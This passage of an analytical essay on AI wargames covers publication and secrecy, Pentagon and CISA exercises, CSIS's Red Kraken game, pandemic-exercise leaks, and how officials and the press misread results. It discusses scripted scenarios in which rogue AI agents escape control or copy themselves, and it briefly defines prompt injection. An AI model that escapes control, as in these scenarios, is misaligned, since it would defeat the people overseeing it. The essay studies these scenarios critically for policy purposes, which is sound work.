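Cybersecurity teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a voluntary set of labels for sharing sensitive information. Red information stays with the people who received it. Recipients may pass amber information to colleagues and clients who need it, though a stricter version of the label limits it to their own organisation. Green information may circulate in the wider professional community but not in public, and anyone may share information labelled "clear". The labels work best when organisers label each part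 of a record separately. In an AI wargame, the scenario might be clear, an account of the decisions green, a company's specific weaknesses amber, and the transcript red.

Review before release lets players correct mistakes and lets security staff remove dangerous details. It also gives a sponsor the chance to soften findings. Organisers can limit that risk by agreeing in advance on a deadline, the permissible grounds for a change, and who makes the final decision. They can also keep the reviewers' comments in writing, so that somebody can later see which sentences were cut and why.

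### Wargames that the Pentagon cannot find

The reasons for keeping wargame results from the public do not justify hiding them from colleagues with security clearances, but the US Department of Defense has trouble sharing wargames even internally. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's games from fiscal years 2017 to 2021. According to GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), these games usually take place in secure facilities because they are classified, and no single office oversees them all.

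In 2015, the deputy secretary of defense told the department's wargaming centres to fill a shared repository with information about their tools and summaries of recent and planned games. The staff who managed it told GAO that its entries were incomplete. Only sponsors who had received money from one fund had to upload anything. Other officials said they didn't contribute because the repository was hard to navigate, had no consistent reporting standards, couldn't hold anything classified above Secret, and was of limited use when so few people took part. Each office that stayed away made the repository less useful to the others. Several officials had never heard of it, and others wrongly believed that nobody maintained it any more.

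The Army, the Navy, the Joint Staff and the agency that runs US spy satellites were building or running their own systems, without rules for regular sharing between them. GAO concluded that some results therefore went unrecorded or never left the organisation that produced them. Designers could not look up whether somebody had already played their game, and officials could not properly compare all the games about one adversary.

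Poor sharing also makes bias harder to catch. Defense officials told GAO that in-house teams may lack the independence to deliver results that embarrass their sponsors, while contractors have a financial reason to please those sponsors. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. A second team with access to the scenario and data might notice that one side won because of an optimistic assumption about the contractor's product.

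The department agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations, but by December 2025 it had given GAO no update on the three about shared data, a master calendar of wargames, and guidance on reporting planned games. GAO had closed three others, all on training wargamers. A ministry that plans a series of AI wargames would do well to start with a single list and a required one-page entry for each game.

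### A simulated attack at Microsoft's offices

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour tabletop exercise about an attack on an AI system. More than 50 experts from government and industry met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The next day, CISA issued a press release that named most of the participating organisations, including OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The release quoted representatives of ten companies, who praised the exercise or stressed the importance of AI security, but it did not mention any problems the exercise had uncovered.

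The press release described the incident only as one "involving an AI-enabled system". The following week, Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* noted that CISA had not disclosed what the incident was. The article called this standard practice for any tabletop exercise. Withholding such details is common but not universal, as RAND's published reports show.

CISA has since published the scenario of the first of two exercises on its web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, which also gives the objectives of both. The second exercise tested a draft of the playbook that CISA later published, but the page doesn't include its scenario or any findings from either exercise.

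Outsiders can therefore judge whether the first incident was plausible, and another agency could play it. They can't learn how quickly participants warned each other, what information companies declined to share, or whether the government's plans worked. The nearest thing to a result is a statement to Axios by Clayton Romans, a CISA official, that the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact in an incident. This is believable and useful, but his statement is the only evidence readers have for it.

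CISA had good reason to protect the companies. If a report had described how a named company mishandled the attack, hackers might have learned something and the company might have declined the next invitation. But CISA could still have published a short list of problems without names. The public would have learned more from a sentence such as "several participants did not know which agency to call first" than from ten endorsements.

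### The House plays against an AI model

Two years later, on 21 July 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China played a game about AI-enabled attacks on US infrastructure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the think tank behind the Taiwan invasion games mentioned earlier, ran it. CSIS's notice for the event, *Opening Remarks* (2026), offered a webcast of the opening statements but described the game itself as "private and closed-door". According to the notice, general support to CSIS paid for the event.

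At a China-Taiwan war game for lawmakers and their staff, reporters received a readout just before play and heard the opening, then had to leave so that participants could speak more candidly. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) used the readout to describe the premise. In the summer of 2027, China surrounds Taiwan with a huge military exercise, and US intelligence suspects Chinese hackers of targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. The article names five of the lawmakers who took part.

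A readout written before play can contain only premises and plans. Defense One used this one to compare the scenario's date with US spy agencies' judgement that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, which is a helpful check, but reporters could not learn from it what the lawmakers did. Its story also doesn't mention that an AI model played China, which readers need to know to judge what kind of evidence the game produced.

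That fact appears in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), a press release from three days later. The release also shows how hard it is for outsiders to trace a claim to a closed game. Defense One quoted Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who led the members' participation, as saying that China was "three to five months behind us" in AI. In the committee's release, he said that China was "no longer months behind us". The game could not have supplied evidence for the change, because the organisers had assumed from the start that China had advanced AI. An outsider can't tell whether something at the game influenced him, he had heard a new estimate elsewhere, or he was just putting the point more strongly.

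The organisers published the fullest account. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding explain that each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as logistics software and stolen credentials. A side won a target by placing three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, the lawmakers spread their defences widely. The AI model, which CSIS named Red Kraken, first attacked West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then added logistics software and IT services to its targets, and finally attacked undefended AI-enabled logistics software.

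Jensen and Harding credit the model with adapting to the lawmakers' choices. Publishing even this much of the rules lets a reader see another explanation. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target. An attacker who saw this could put five on each of four targets and win all four. If both sides have the same number of tokens, and at least three each, an attacker who moves second can always win at least one target by attacking the least defended one. CSIS describes Red Kraken's attacks as responses to the lawmakers' defences, so the rules may have guaranteed it some success whoever was playing China.

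The account does not say how many tokens there were, in what order each side committed them, or how a win was converted into days of disruption, so outsiders cannot check whether a better defence would have saved the ports. It is also unclear how much of the ending was decided during play. Defense One reported that the final scenario involved prompt injection, in which attackers trick an AI system into following malicious instructions. CSIS lists prompt injection last among the ten targets but describes a third move in which the model chose to attack logistics software. Perhaps the reporter mistook the last item on the list for the last stage of the game, or perhaps the designers had scripted part of the ending. The record of moves would show which explanation is correct.

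CSIS draws a large conclusion from one run. Jensen and Harding write that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained AI model can mimic Beijing, but they do not compare the model's choices with those of Chinese planners or of human experts playing China. They also urge Congress to fund more such games and to work with think tanks such as CSIS. Such games may be valuable, but an organisation that recommends its own method has a particular reason to publish the rules and the data. Publishing them need not identify any lawmaker, since the account already refers only to "the U.S. team".

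### Two pandemic exercises that came out anyway

Two pandemic exercises have had their secret reports tested by a real crisis of the same kind, but no government AI exercise has yet. In October 2016, Exercise Cygnus rehearsed Britain's response to a severe influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part, including ministers, officials from 13 government departments and staff from the health service and prisons. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) went to all participants in July 2017 but not to the public. As Dyer reported in The BMJ, it warned that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic.

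In April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, Moosa Qureshi, a hospital doctor, requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act and began legal action. *NHS doctor considers further legal action after Cygnus Exercise findings leaked* (2020), by his law firm, Leigh Day, notes that press reports had called the findings "too terrifying" to publish. On 7 May, the Guardian published a leaked copy. The health department still put off its decision four times between June and September, according to a timeline on the campaign site Cygnus Reports. On 28 September, the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, ordered the department to respond within 20 working days.

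The government's private reasoning later became public through the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry. In *Publishing the Report into Exercise Cygnus* (2020), a letter to Prime Minister Boris Johnson dated 2 October, Health Secretary Matt Hancock gave three reasons for the earlier refusals. He argued that ministers and officials needed to be able to discuss lessons candidly while work on them continued, and that descriptions of extreme measures could confuse and worry people during a different pandemic. He also argued that publication would increase the pressure to release reports on other exercises, some of which might concern national security.

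These are serious reasons, but they had become weak by then. Officials need time to discuss a report, but three years is a long time, and if unfinished work justifies secrecy, a government can avoid publishing by never finishing the work. In 2020 a reader might have mistaken an influenza plan for current policy, but publishing in 2017 would have avoided that risk. After the leak, people who wanted to be alarmed could already read the report, and continued secrecy mostly encouraged them to suspect that worse was still hidden.

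Hancock now favoured release, partly because it would let the government "tell a positive narrative" about lessons that had helped against Covid-19. He added that the overdue reply to the information request was weakening the government's legal position. He told Johnson that there were no major gaps in the response to Cygnus, but that some work was still under way and some had competed with other priorities. When Hancock published the report on 20 October, he told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. Both statements can be true, but the public one left out the unfinished work. It also left out the legal campaign, as Coombes points out in *Moosa Qureshi*, her interview with him for The BMJ.

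Hancock was right that publication would lead to further requests. Qureshi wondered why the Cygnus report had nothing on protective equipment or intensive-care capacity, so he asked about every pandemic exercise of the past five years. Public Health England sent him a table of 11 exercises and workshops. In one, Exercise Alice, about 40 officials met in February 2016 to discuss an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Coombes reports that the officials agreed on the need for enough protective equipment, hospital beds and trained staff, and that the report on Alice called for contact tracing. Those needs would arise in almost any coronavirus pandemic, although Alice was not a forecast of Covid-19.

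Public Health England resisted releasing the Alice report until October 2021. According to The London Economic, it had argued that publication could cause unnecessary public concern and reduce confidence in the response to Covid-19. Protecting confidence is a poor reason for secrecy here, because people may have been right to have less of it. Until the report came out, critics and defenders of the government argued about a country that had supposedly prepared only for influenza, and neither side could see evidence that would have improved the argument.

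The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise in 2019 with federal agencies and 12 states. KFF Health News' *Government Pandemic Simulations Over Past Year Highlighted U.S. Vulnerabilities* summarises the scenario, in which an influenza virus from China infects 110 million Americans and kills 586,000. HHS completed a draft report in October 2019, and The New York Times revealed its contents in March 2020, when the real pandemic was already spreading. The draft described federal agencies competing over who was in charge, and hospitals and state officials struggling to find out what equipment was available, according to a copy of the article saved by News Sniffer, which tracks changes to news stories.

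The draft was marked "not to be disclosed" and "For Official Use Only", a label for unclassified information that an agency wants to keep within government. Officials can see from those markings how to handle a document, but not what harm its release would cause. An agency can reasonably want to finish a draft before publishing it, but that reason no longer applies once the final version exists. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is marked as requested on 4 May 2020 and released on 16 September, so the requester waited four and a half months for it during the pandemic.

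Because of the leak, HHS also lost control over which findings people heard first. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) recorded successes as well as failures. For example, conference calls had helped federal agencies coordinate their public messages, despite technical trouble at the start. The news story understandably emphasised the confusion. If HHS had released the draft's main findings in the autumn of 2019, it could have presented both the successes and the failures when readers were calmer and there were still a few months to ask what the department was doing in response.

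It is harder to show that secrecy made either country's response worse. Cygnus participants had the report for almost three years before the pandemic, and many of the problems remained. Publication would have added outside pressure, which might or might not have helped. The harm is clearer for people who could have used the work but never saw it. After Cygnus, the health service wrote a paper on how to choose between patients if hospitals ran out of capacity. According to Coombes, nobody discussed its guidance with front-line staff, and doctors faced those choices in 2020 without national advice. The paper came out only after the Information Commissioner ordered its release.

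### Are all the runs listed?

An organiser can also mislead readers by publishing accurate reports of only some games. Suppose a group plays a scenario ten times and the AI takes over in three of the games. The organiser writes up only those three because the other seven were dull. Readers will probably think the AI wins every time. Three wins in three games give an exact 95% confidence interval for the AI's win rate of 29% to 100%, while three wins in ten give 7% to 65%.

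A ministry is more likely to do the opposite and publish the exercises that went well. In both cases, the remedy is for the organiser to list every run, including the dull ones and those that ended well, with its date, scenario, number of players and a few words on how it ended. If a report stays secret, the organiser gives the reason in the list. Ideally, the organiser enters each run before play, when nobody knows whether the result will be exciting or embarrassing.

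Such a list reveals very little. The table that Public Health England sent to Qureshi contained only dates, names and diseases, but from it he learned that a coronavirus exercise existed and what to ask for. The AI cases differ in how fully they provide such a list. RAND accounts for all four runs of Robot Insurgency. CISA lists two exercises but gives no outcome for either. CSIS describes one game against Red Kraken and does not mention any test games, although designers normally test a game before guests arrive. If the model attacked West Coast ports in every test, its opening move in July was a habit and is weak evidence of how it responds to opponents.

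The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls on the UK's governments to publish a report on every civil emergency exercise within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it, and to keep them all in one online archive. The government's reply was narrower. It will aim to publish the findings of Tier 1 exercises, the large national ones, and warns that a report may take up to 12 months, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. That would include Cygnus, but probably not Alice, which involved only 40 officials.

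## Briefing officials, and what makes an exercise change policy

Officials who could act on an AI wargame often know it only from a briefing. In October 2017, the Military Operations Research Society brought together experienced wargamers to discuss which games make a difference to the US Department of Defense. Their report, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), includes the complaint that stakeholders rarely read the full account of a game and prefer the hot-wash briefing, which collects first reactions before anyone has compared notes. The group calls this briefing "analytically invalid", and officials who rely on it hear the least checked part of the record.

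### Starting from the decision

A sound briefing starts with the decision that the official has to make. Next come the premises, what the players did, where they disagreed, and what would change the finding. The briefing ends with a recommendation that names who should carry it out and by when. An invented briefing based on Robot Insurgency, RAND's exercise about a cyberattack by AI agents, might run as follows:

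> You have to decide by March whether to prepare instructions for the public on dangerous machines. Our evidence comes from four two-hour exercises with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials. The designers wrote the attack into the scenario, so the exercises don't show how likely it is. In two of the four, players discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians could help destroy dangerous machines, and others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems the country needs. They did not reach agreement. Our own recommendation, which did not come from the players, is that the emergency-management agency check by January whether existing emergency instructions already cover such machines. If they do, we would drop the proposal to prepare new ones.

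An official who is called away after three sentences has still heard that the exercises cannot show how likely the attack is. The briefing should include the players' disagreement because the official may have to choose between the same options. The sentence about dropping the proposal gives the official something to check without rerunning the game.

Briefings also reach people they weren't written for. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Ellie Bartels, then an assistant policy analyst at RAND, observes that many wargame reports give the main findings without the design. This can work for a small group that knows the game, but new readers find it hard to judge whether the results are credible. Slides are even easier to pass around than reports, so the game's premise should appear on the same slide as the finding.

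The 2017 group advises analysts to use the sponsor's own terms and to keep the sponsor informed of outcomes, so that unexpected results meet less resistance. Both are sensible, but a sponsor who hears an unwelcome result early also has more time to get it softened. Analysts therefore need to keep the same written record of changes as in a review before release.

### Questions to ask of any game

An official rarely has time to redo the analysis, but a few questions will expose most weak findings:

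- What did the designers fix before play?
- Could the government's plan have failed? If the rules protected it, its success is no evidence in its favour.
- Who judged the effects of the players' moves, and what did that person know about the technology?
- Who played, and how close are they to the people who would make these decisions?
- How many runs were there, and how did the others end?
- Which statements came from players, and which did the analysts add?
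- What evidence from outside the game supports the finding?
- What would you have recommended if the game had ended differently? If the answer is "the same thing", the recommendation did not come from the game's ending.

Asking who judged the moves can uncover unintended errors. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study from the US research organisation CNA and the Naval War College, reprints an essay by Robert Rubel, the wargamer who doubted that separate games could serve as data points. Rubel recalls a large game for war-college students in which a computer model assessed the moves. The officers commanding friendly aircraft kept complaining about the results. The staff investigated and found that the model gave those aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure that predated infrared imaging and night-vision goggles.

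The officers noticed because they knew what aircraft could do at night. Few players in an AI wargame would know whether a facilitator had set the chance of catching a self-copying system too low, because there is much less experience to compare it with. An official should therefore ask what the facilitator assumed and show it to someone who tests AI systems.

### Validity and utility

The 2017 group separated a game's validity from its utility. A game is valid if its objectives are suited to gaming and shape its design, the players follow that design, and the analysis and reporting are honest and complete. A game has utility if stakeholders act on it in a way that observably affects national security, or if the participants gain something from it. The group adds that utility can be negative.

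This distinction allows for two cases that the word "successful" would obscure. A careful AI game can be valid but have almost no utility, for example if its report reaches a ministry a month after the minister has signed the contract. A badly designed game can also have a large effect. Suppose a company that sells monitoring software sponsors a game in which monitoring always catches the AI, and the government then buys the software and cancels its other precautions. The game has changed policy, but it may have made the country less safe.

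Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired the group, counts the sponsor's acceptance of a game as part of its utility, whereas Gil Cardona, who worked on wargames at the US European Command, calls the sponsor "the key vote in terms of validity". Cardona considers a game valid if the sponsor leaves satisfied and the objectives were met. Downes-Martin's position is stronger. Cardona also warns against using games to justify what people already believed, but a sponsor's satisfaction cannot reveal that problem, since a sponsor who wanted support for a purchase will be pleased to get it.

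According to the group, the true opposite of a valid and useful game is a "malign" game, which appears valid but leads a decision-maker to act badly. Half of the group worked on how to build one, expecting this to reveal dangers that a list of good practices leaves out. Their methods include putting advocates of an idea on the team that judges moves, keeping the decision-maker away until the final briefing, and leaving inconvenient events out of the narrative.

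The group also borrows three warning signs from a study of scientific fraud: people thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody expected their experiments to be precisely reproducible. AI wargames nearly always show the third sign, because no two groups play alike. The group adds that these signs are a reason to look more closely, not proof that anybody cheated.

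### Between the analyst and the sponsor

Most failures between analysts and sponsors can happen without fraud. Weuve and colleagues define a wargame pathology as the reason a game fails to meet objectives that a game could have met. Their list of pathologies, drawn from their own experience and theories of game design, shows what can go wrong but not how often.

An exercise can go wrong when its sponsor has an unstated aim. A ministry might say it wants to test its response to an escaped AI when it mainly wants a larger budget for its cybersecurity office. Weuve and colleagues advise designers to find out about such aims because they affect the whole game. They accept using a game to demonstrate an idea or bring people together, as long as the organisers list this among the objectives. An organiser who hopes to make officials more worried about AI should list that aim too, because readers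 will otherwise mistake the officials' worry for an independent finding.

A sponsor with a preferred answer can also settle the outcome before the players arrive. Rubel describes events in which the sponsor's staff do the planning and evaluation beforehand, and hand-picked participants then discuss the results. He calls this a BOGSAT, short for "Bunch of Guys Sitting Around a Table". His test is whether the report describes what happened in the game or only what people said. By that test, RAND's two-turn exercises are discussions too, although the scripting does not mean RAND wanted a particular answer. A briefing that says such an exercise "demonstrated" how a rogue AI would spread overstates the result.

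After a game, its sponsor may like to say that it "validated the concept". Weuve and colleagues call this declaring victory and treat it as a conclusion without an analysis. In their view, games raise issues but do not teach lessons. If a ministry's emergency plan works in one game, an honest report would list the problems the plan faced, those it did not face, and the rulings that favoured it.

Weuve and colleagues also warn that a sponsor may reject an inconvenient conclusion, or lose patience and leave the "quick look" written straight after the game as the only report. For example, a quick look might report that players wanted the power to shut down data centres. A week later, an analyst comparing the notes might find that they wanted it only after the facilitator had suggested it. If the minister has already announced a new law, that correction will be unwelcome. A quick look should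 therefore state when the full analysis will replace it, and should not recommend anything hard to reverse.

Downes-Martin and colleagues propose that the sponsor help play the opposing side, but neither play its own side nor judge moves. They also propose an independent review board with real power to examine everything from the objectives to the analysis. Rubel goes further and proposes that the Department of Defense or Congress set up a wargaming inspector general. These remedies rest on long professional experience, but neither document compares games that had such safeguards with games that did not.

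The group advises analysts to keep the game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, without letting them drive it, to help the sponsor accept the result. This is especially difficult in an AI game. A sponsor who thinks AI systems can never act without human direction will find any loss-of-control scenario absurd, but changing the scenario to fit that belief would remove the loss of control it is meant to examine. The analyst can instead explain that the game sets this belief aside, and direct the sponsor to evidence from tests of real systems.

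### Laundering a decision through a language model

Language-model wargames make it much easier to get a desired answer. Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin, who both worked on Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues' *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), a paper about language models in open-ended wargames, argued in 2026 that such a game can launder a decision already made. Laundering a decision means passing it through a procedure that looks independent, so that officials can present their own preference as the result.

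An official who has already decided to recommend a military strike might want a game to support it. With human players, he would have to find a dozen people and hope that they agreed. With a language model, his staff can change a few words in the instructions and play again in minutes. If each version of the instructions has only a 10% chance of producing the desired result, and the versions are independent, ten versions have a 65% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The staff can then report the version that worked without lying about it. There are also no human players who might tell a colleague afterwards that the game felt rigged.

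A small change to a wargame's set-up can have a large effect on its outcome. In the War on the Rocks experiments mentioned earlier, models stopped avoiding war once one side had an explicit objective. An official who wants an exercise to end in escalation, or in restraint, could learn from those experiments which part of the set-up to change first.

An ambiguous result also makes laundering easier. Another essay in War on the Rocks describes two sweeping and opposite interpretations of one study of language models in nuclear crises. Some commentators took it as proof that AI would introduce dangerous new paths to escalation into military decisions. Others thought it showed that AI could explore strategic options cheaply and at scale. The essay rejects both, arguing that such games provide data about language models. An official who accepts the second interpretation is especially likely to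 accept a laundered decision, because he will treat the model's choice as advice about strategy.

Riedl and Matlin call for an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and an auditable one lets an outsider check each step. For a language-model game that will inform a real decision, an auditor would need at least the model's version, the full instructions, every run including the discarded ones, and evidence that the model behaves like the people it represents. That evidence is the hardest to supply, because researchers can't observe heads of state in a series of real nuclear crises for comparison.

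The file should also record when officials made up their minds. If the memorandum recommending a strike was written before the game's first run, the game cannot have influenced it. A date is easy to check, and recording it is useful for games with human players too.

### From CISA's exercises to its playbook

Uptake is a traceable effect of an exercise on a plan, budget, rule or institution. The best evidence would be an earlier plan without a measure, a later plan that includes it, and a record linking the change to the exercise. A participant's recollection is weaker evidence, and an official's remark that the exercise was valuable is weaker still, since officials usually thank the organizers out of courtesy.

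CISA's exercises on AI security incidents have the clearest link to official guidance of any AI exercises discussed so far. CISA held the first in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices, and used the second to test a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It released the finished playbook in January 2025 (CISA, 2025). The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, what protections cover that information, and what CISA will do when it receives it.

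Cisco, which took part in the exercises, gives much the same account. Its *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* credits the exercises with providing insights for the playbook and the second one with making it practical. Cisco is a useful witness to the sequence of events, but its opinion of the playbook should carry less weight because the company helped write it.

The documents support the claim that the exercises contributed to the playbook, but not that they caused it. CISA's page presents the playbook as the intended product of the exercises, and the agency might have written a similar one after a few meetings. A playbook about information sharing was also likely from the start, because three of the four objectives CISA lists for the exercises mention it. To learn what the exercises changed, a reader would need to compare the draft that went into the second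 exercise with the version that came out of it, and know the reason for each difference.

The blogger josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, praised CISA's exercise as valuable but thought its subject, "information sharing", too broad to be much help. He wanted to know what information each party lacks and what incentive would persuade others to provide it. The playbook addresses part of this by setting out processes and protections. The processes are voluntary, so whether a company with an embarrassing security failure uses them depends on its incentives.

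Publishing a playbook also does not guarantee that people will change what they do. In its release notice, CISA urged partners to build the playbook into their own incident-response procedures and to send feedback, but the notice does not show how many did. A count of companies that had changed their procedures would be evidence of wider uptake. Evidence that they handled an incident better as a result would be more valuable but much harder to get.

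### The exercises with European officials

One advantage of the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France was that senior officials played, so nobody had to persuade them to read a report first. Another was that the organisers based the scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, so sceptical players could consult that evidence instead of relying only on what the designers had imagined.

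The summary that Shamir and colleagues published in July 2026 lists the participants' priorities but mentions no resulting change to a plan, budget or law. This doesn't show that the exercises failed, because governments can take years to change a crisis plan and may not announce the change. The priorities are specific enough that later policy could be traced to them. For instance, participants wanted to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. If the Dutch government adopted such a threshold next year, its explanatory papers might cite the exercise, or an official who took part might have drafted the text.

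Without such a link, a new threshold would be weak evidence that the exercise changed policy, because a real AI incident, a European law or advice from another institute could have led to the same measure. The organisers could make the cause easier to identify by asking each ministry what its plans contained before the exercise and again a year later. They would also need to ask why anything had changed, preferably by speaking to somebody who had not attended.

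### SIGMA and Proud Prophet

People often cite two Cold War games, one as a warning that leaders ignored and the other as a warning that they heeded. In both cases, it is easier to establish what happened in the game than how it affected policy.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held the games SIGMA I-64 and SIGMA II-64 in April and September 1964 to explore the war in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the President's national security adviser, played in the second. In the games, American bombing did not make North Vietnam give up, and the war grew. The United States still began a sustained bombing campaign in March 1965 and sent its first combat units that month. The historian H. R. McMaster, in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), treats the games as a warning that policymakers did not heed.

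Several explanations fit these events. Officials may have dismissed the result as a product of the rules. They may have believed it and still thought withdrawal would be worse. Or the result may never have reached the President in a form that forced him to consider it. To separate these explanations, a historian has to look for references to the game in papers that officials wrote before the bombing began. Memoirs written after the war are less reliable because the writers knew how it had ended. The case does show that the presence of senior officials at a game is not enough to make a government follow its result.

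Proud Prophet, a wargame held in June 1983, simulated a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took part. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the political scientist Paul Bracken writes that the game escalated to a nuclear exchange that killed about half a billion people. He credits it with turning the administration away from ideas about limited nuclear war.

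This may be right, since the people who would have advised the President had seen in the game where such ideas led. But other events may also have softened American policy. In October 1983, President Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack, had left him greatly depressed. The following month, the NATO exercise Able Archer raised fears that Moscow might mistake it for a real attack, although historians disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and changed relations between the two countries. A softer American policy after 1983 is therefore weak evidence for any one of these causes. A revised war plan or directive whose drafters cited the game would be stronger evidence of its influence.

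The two stories also show how later events can give a wargame a reputation for influence. Few people would now remember SIGMA if the Vietnam War had gone well, and games whose warnings proved baseless are not as well known. The most famous examples are therefore not a representative sample of wargames.

### Which choices make a difference

Wargamers have firm views about what makes officials act on a game. The evidence behind those views is thin.

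The most common advice is to have officials play. Bartels writes that participants learn the most from a wargame, partly because they must act in someone else's role. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), an educational video from Stanford's Hoover Institution, claims that senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they have played, and that vivid results can persuade them more than models do. It cites no study for either claim. Carroll's experiments on imagined events offer some indirect support, but they measured what students expected, not whether anyone acted differently. SIGMA is a counterexample, but it is only one case.

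Bartels argues that games are most useful early, when officials are still working out what the problem is, and that results come too late once stakeholders are reasonably sure of their approach. Downes-Martin and colleagues also want the report to arrive in time for the decision. A report cannot influence a decision that nobody is willing to reopen, but that does not show that an earlier report would have made a difference. The CISA exercises fit this advice well, since one came before the playbook and another came while it was still a draft.

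An official can act on a specific recommendation, such as "give the duty officer a list of data-centre operators", more easily than on "improve coordination". Specific advice is also easier to trace, which makes it hard to study uptake fairly. A minor change to a form is documented, but a general warning might change how a dozen officials think without appearing in any document.

Naming an owner is standard in emergency management, whose report form has a space for one, but that doesn't show that it works. CISA was in an unusually strong position because it ran the exercises, wrote the playbook and published it. Its officials also took part, the timing was good and the product was specific, so this one case cannot show which factor mattered. Ownership also has limits, since the Pentagon has been silent on some of the GAO recommendations it had accepted.

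Publicity has the least predictable effect. It can make a finding harder for a ministry to forget, and press coverage and legal pressure helped to get Britain's Cygnus report published, but publishing a report does not ensure that its recommendations are carried out. Publicity can also serve the organisation that wanted the finding. PolicyEd observes that organisations have changed a game's rules to influence the outcome and leaked results that helped their cause, so an official who reads about a closed game in the newspaper has reason to ask who gained from the story.

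A government that runs many exercises could test some of this advice. It could take 40 recommendations, randomly choose 20 to receive a named owner and a deadline, and ask an auditor two years later which of the 40 officials had carried out. If officials had carried out 12 of the 20 with owners and 6 of the 20 without, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. With 80 recommendations and the same proportions, the figure would be about 1%. A single AI exercise is unlikely to produce that many sensible recommendations, so several ministries would have to pool theirs.

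### Why influence is not proof

Even a complete record of which findings officials adopted would not show whether those findings were right. Officials may adopt a finding because it is cheap to implement, because it came from someone they trust, because it supports what they already planned to do, or because playing the game frightened them. None of these reasons depends on whether AI systems would behave as the game's designers assumed.

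The wargames that greatly overestimated casualties before the 1991 Gulf War were very influential. SIGMA had much less visible influence, even though its warning about bombing held up.

Measures that prepare for a disaster are especially hard to evaluate. Suppose that, after an AI wargame, a government builds a separate communications network for emergencies and no AI attack follows. The network may have deterred an attacker, or nobody may have been planning an attack. The government can at least test the network by switching off the ordinary one for an hour and seeing who can still reach whom.

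## How the press reports games in which AI escapes control

Most people who hear about an AI wargame learn of it from a news story, and the plot is the easiest part for a reporter to describe. In many of these games the designers wrote the plot, so a news story can retell it accurately and still leave readers thinking that the players or the researchers discovered it. The simplest check is to compare each sentence of the story with the sentence it came from and ask whether the original described the script, the players or the real world.

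### Scripted events that read like findings

RAND's report on Robot Insurgency contains many passages that reporters could mistakenly present as real events. Smith and colleagues introduce their key takeaways with a scenario in which "the United States comes under a massive cyberattack from rogue AI agents". Without the words "a scenario in which", this reads like news of an actual attack. Later they write that the United States had "never before (within the exercise)" faced a threat from an autonomous being that lived mainly in cyberspace. An editor short of space would probably cut the words in brackets first, and the sentence would then seem to describe real history.

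Press reports can also misrepresent the AI's silence. In the second turn, the rogue agent did not communicate with the players, who had to guess at its goals and asked for a better understanding of its motives. The designers had decided that the agent would be silent, so a headline such as "Rogue AI refuses to talk to US officials in simulation" would present their decision as the AI's. "Players facing a silent AI wanted to know what it was after" is a duller headline, but it reports how the players responded.

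Reporters need to be as careful with players' opinions as with the game's plot. A headline such as "US could not stop a rogue AI, RAND finds" would present the players' doubts as a finding of RAND's research.

The exaggeration sometimes comes from the organisers. Girven describes the goal of the exercises as preparedness, not prediction, but writes elsewhere that RAND is "testing whether society can maintain control". A reporter could fairly quote that and ask whether society succeeded. But every Robot Insurgency group learned in the second turn that the AI had already escaped, so no advice from the players could have maintained control.

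*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter post about another RAND exercise called Cyber Surprise, handles most of this well. It calls the scenario fictional and tells the plot in one place. In the scenario, China has built an AI system that repairs software at unprecedented speed, and American spies start losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit US factories, banks and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The post describes the players' ideas only after the plot, so a reader can tell that people came up with them. Many players in the six sessions wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested trying to acquire the model.

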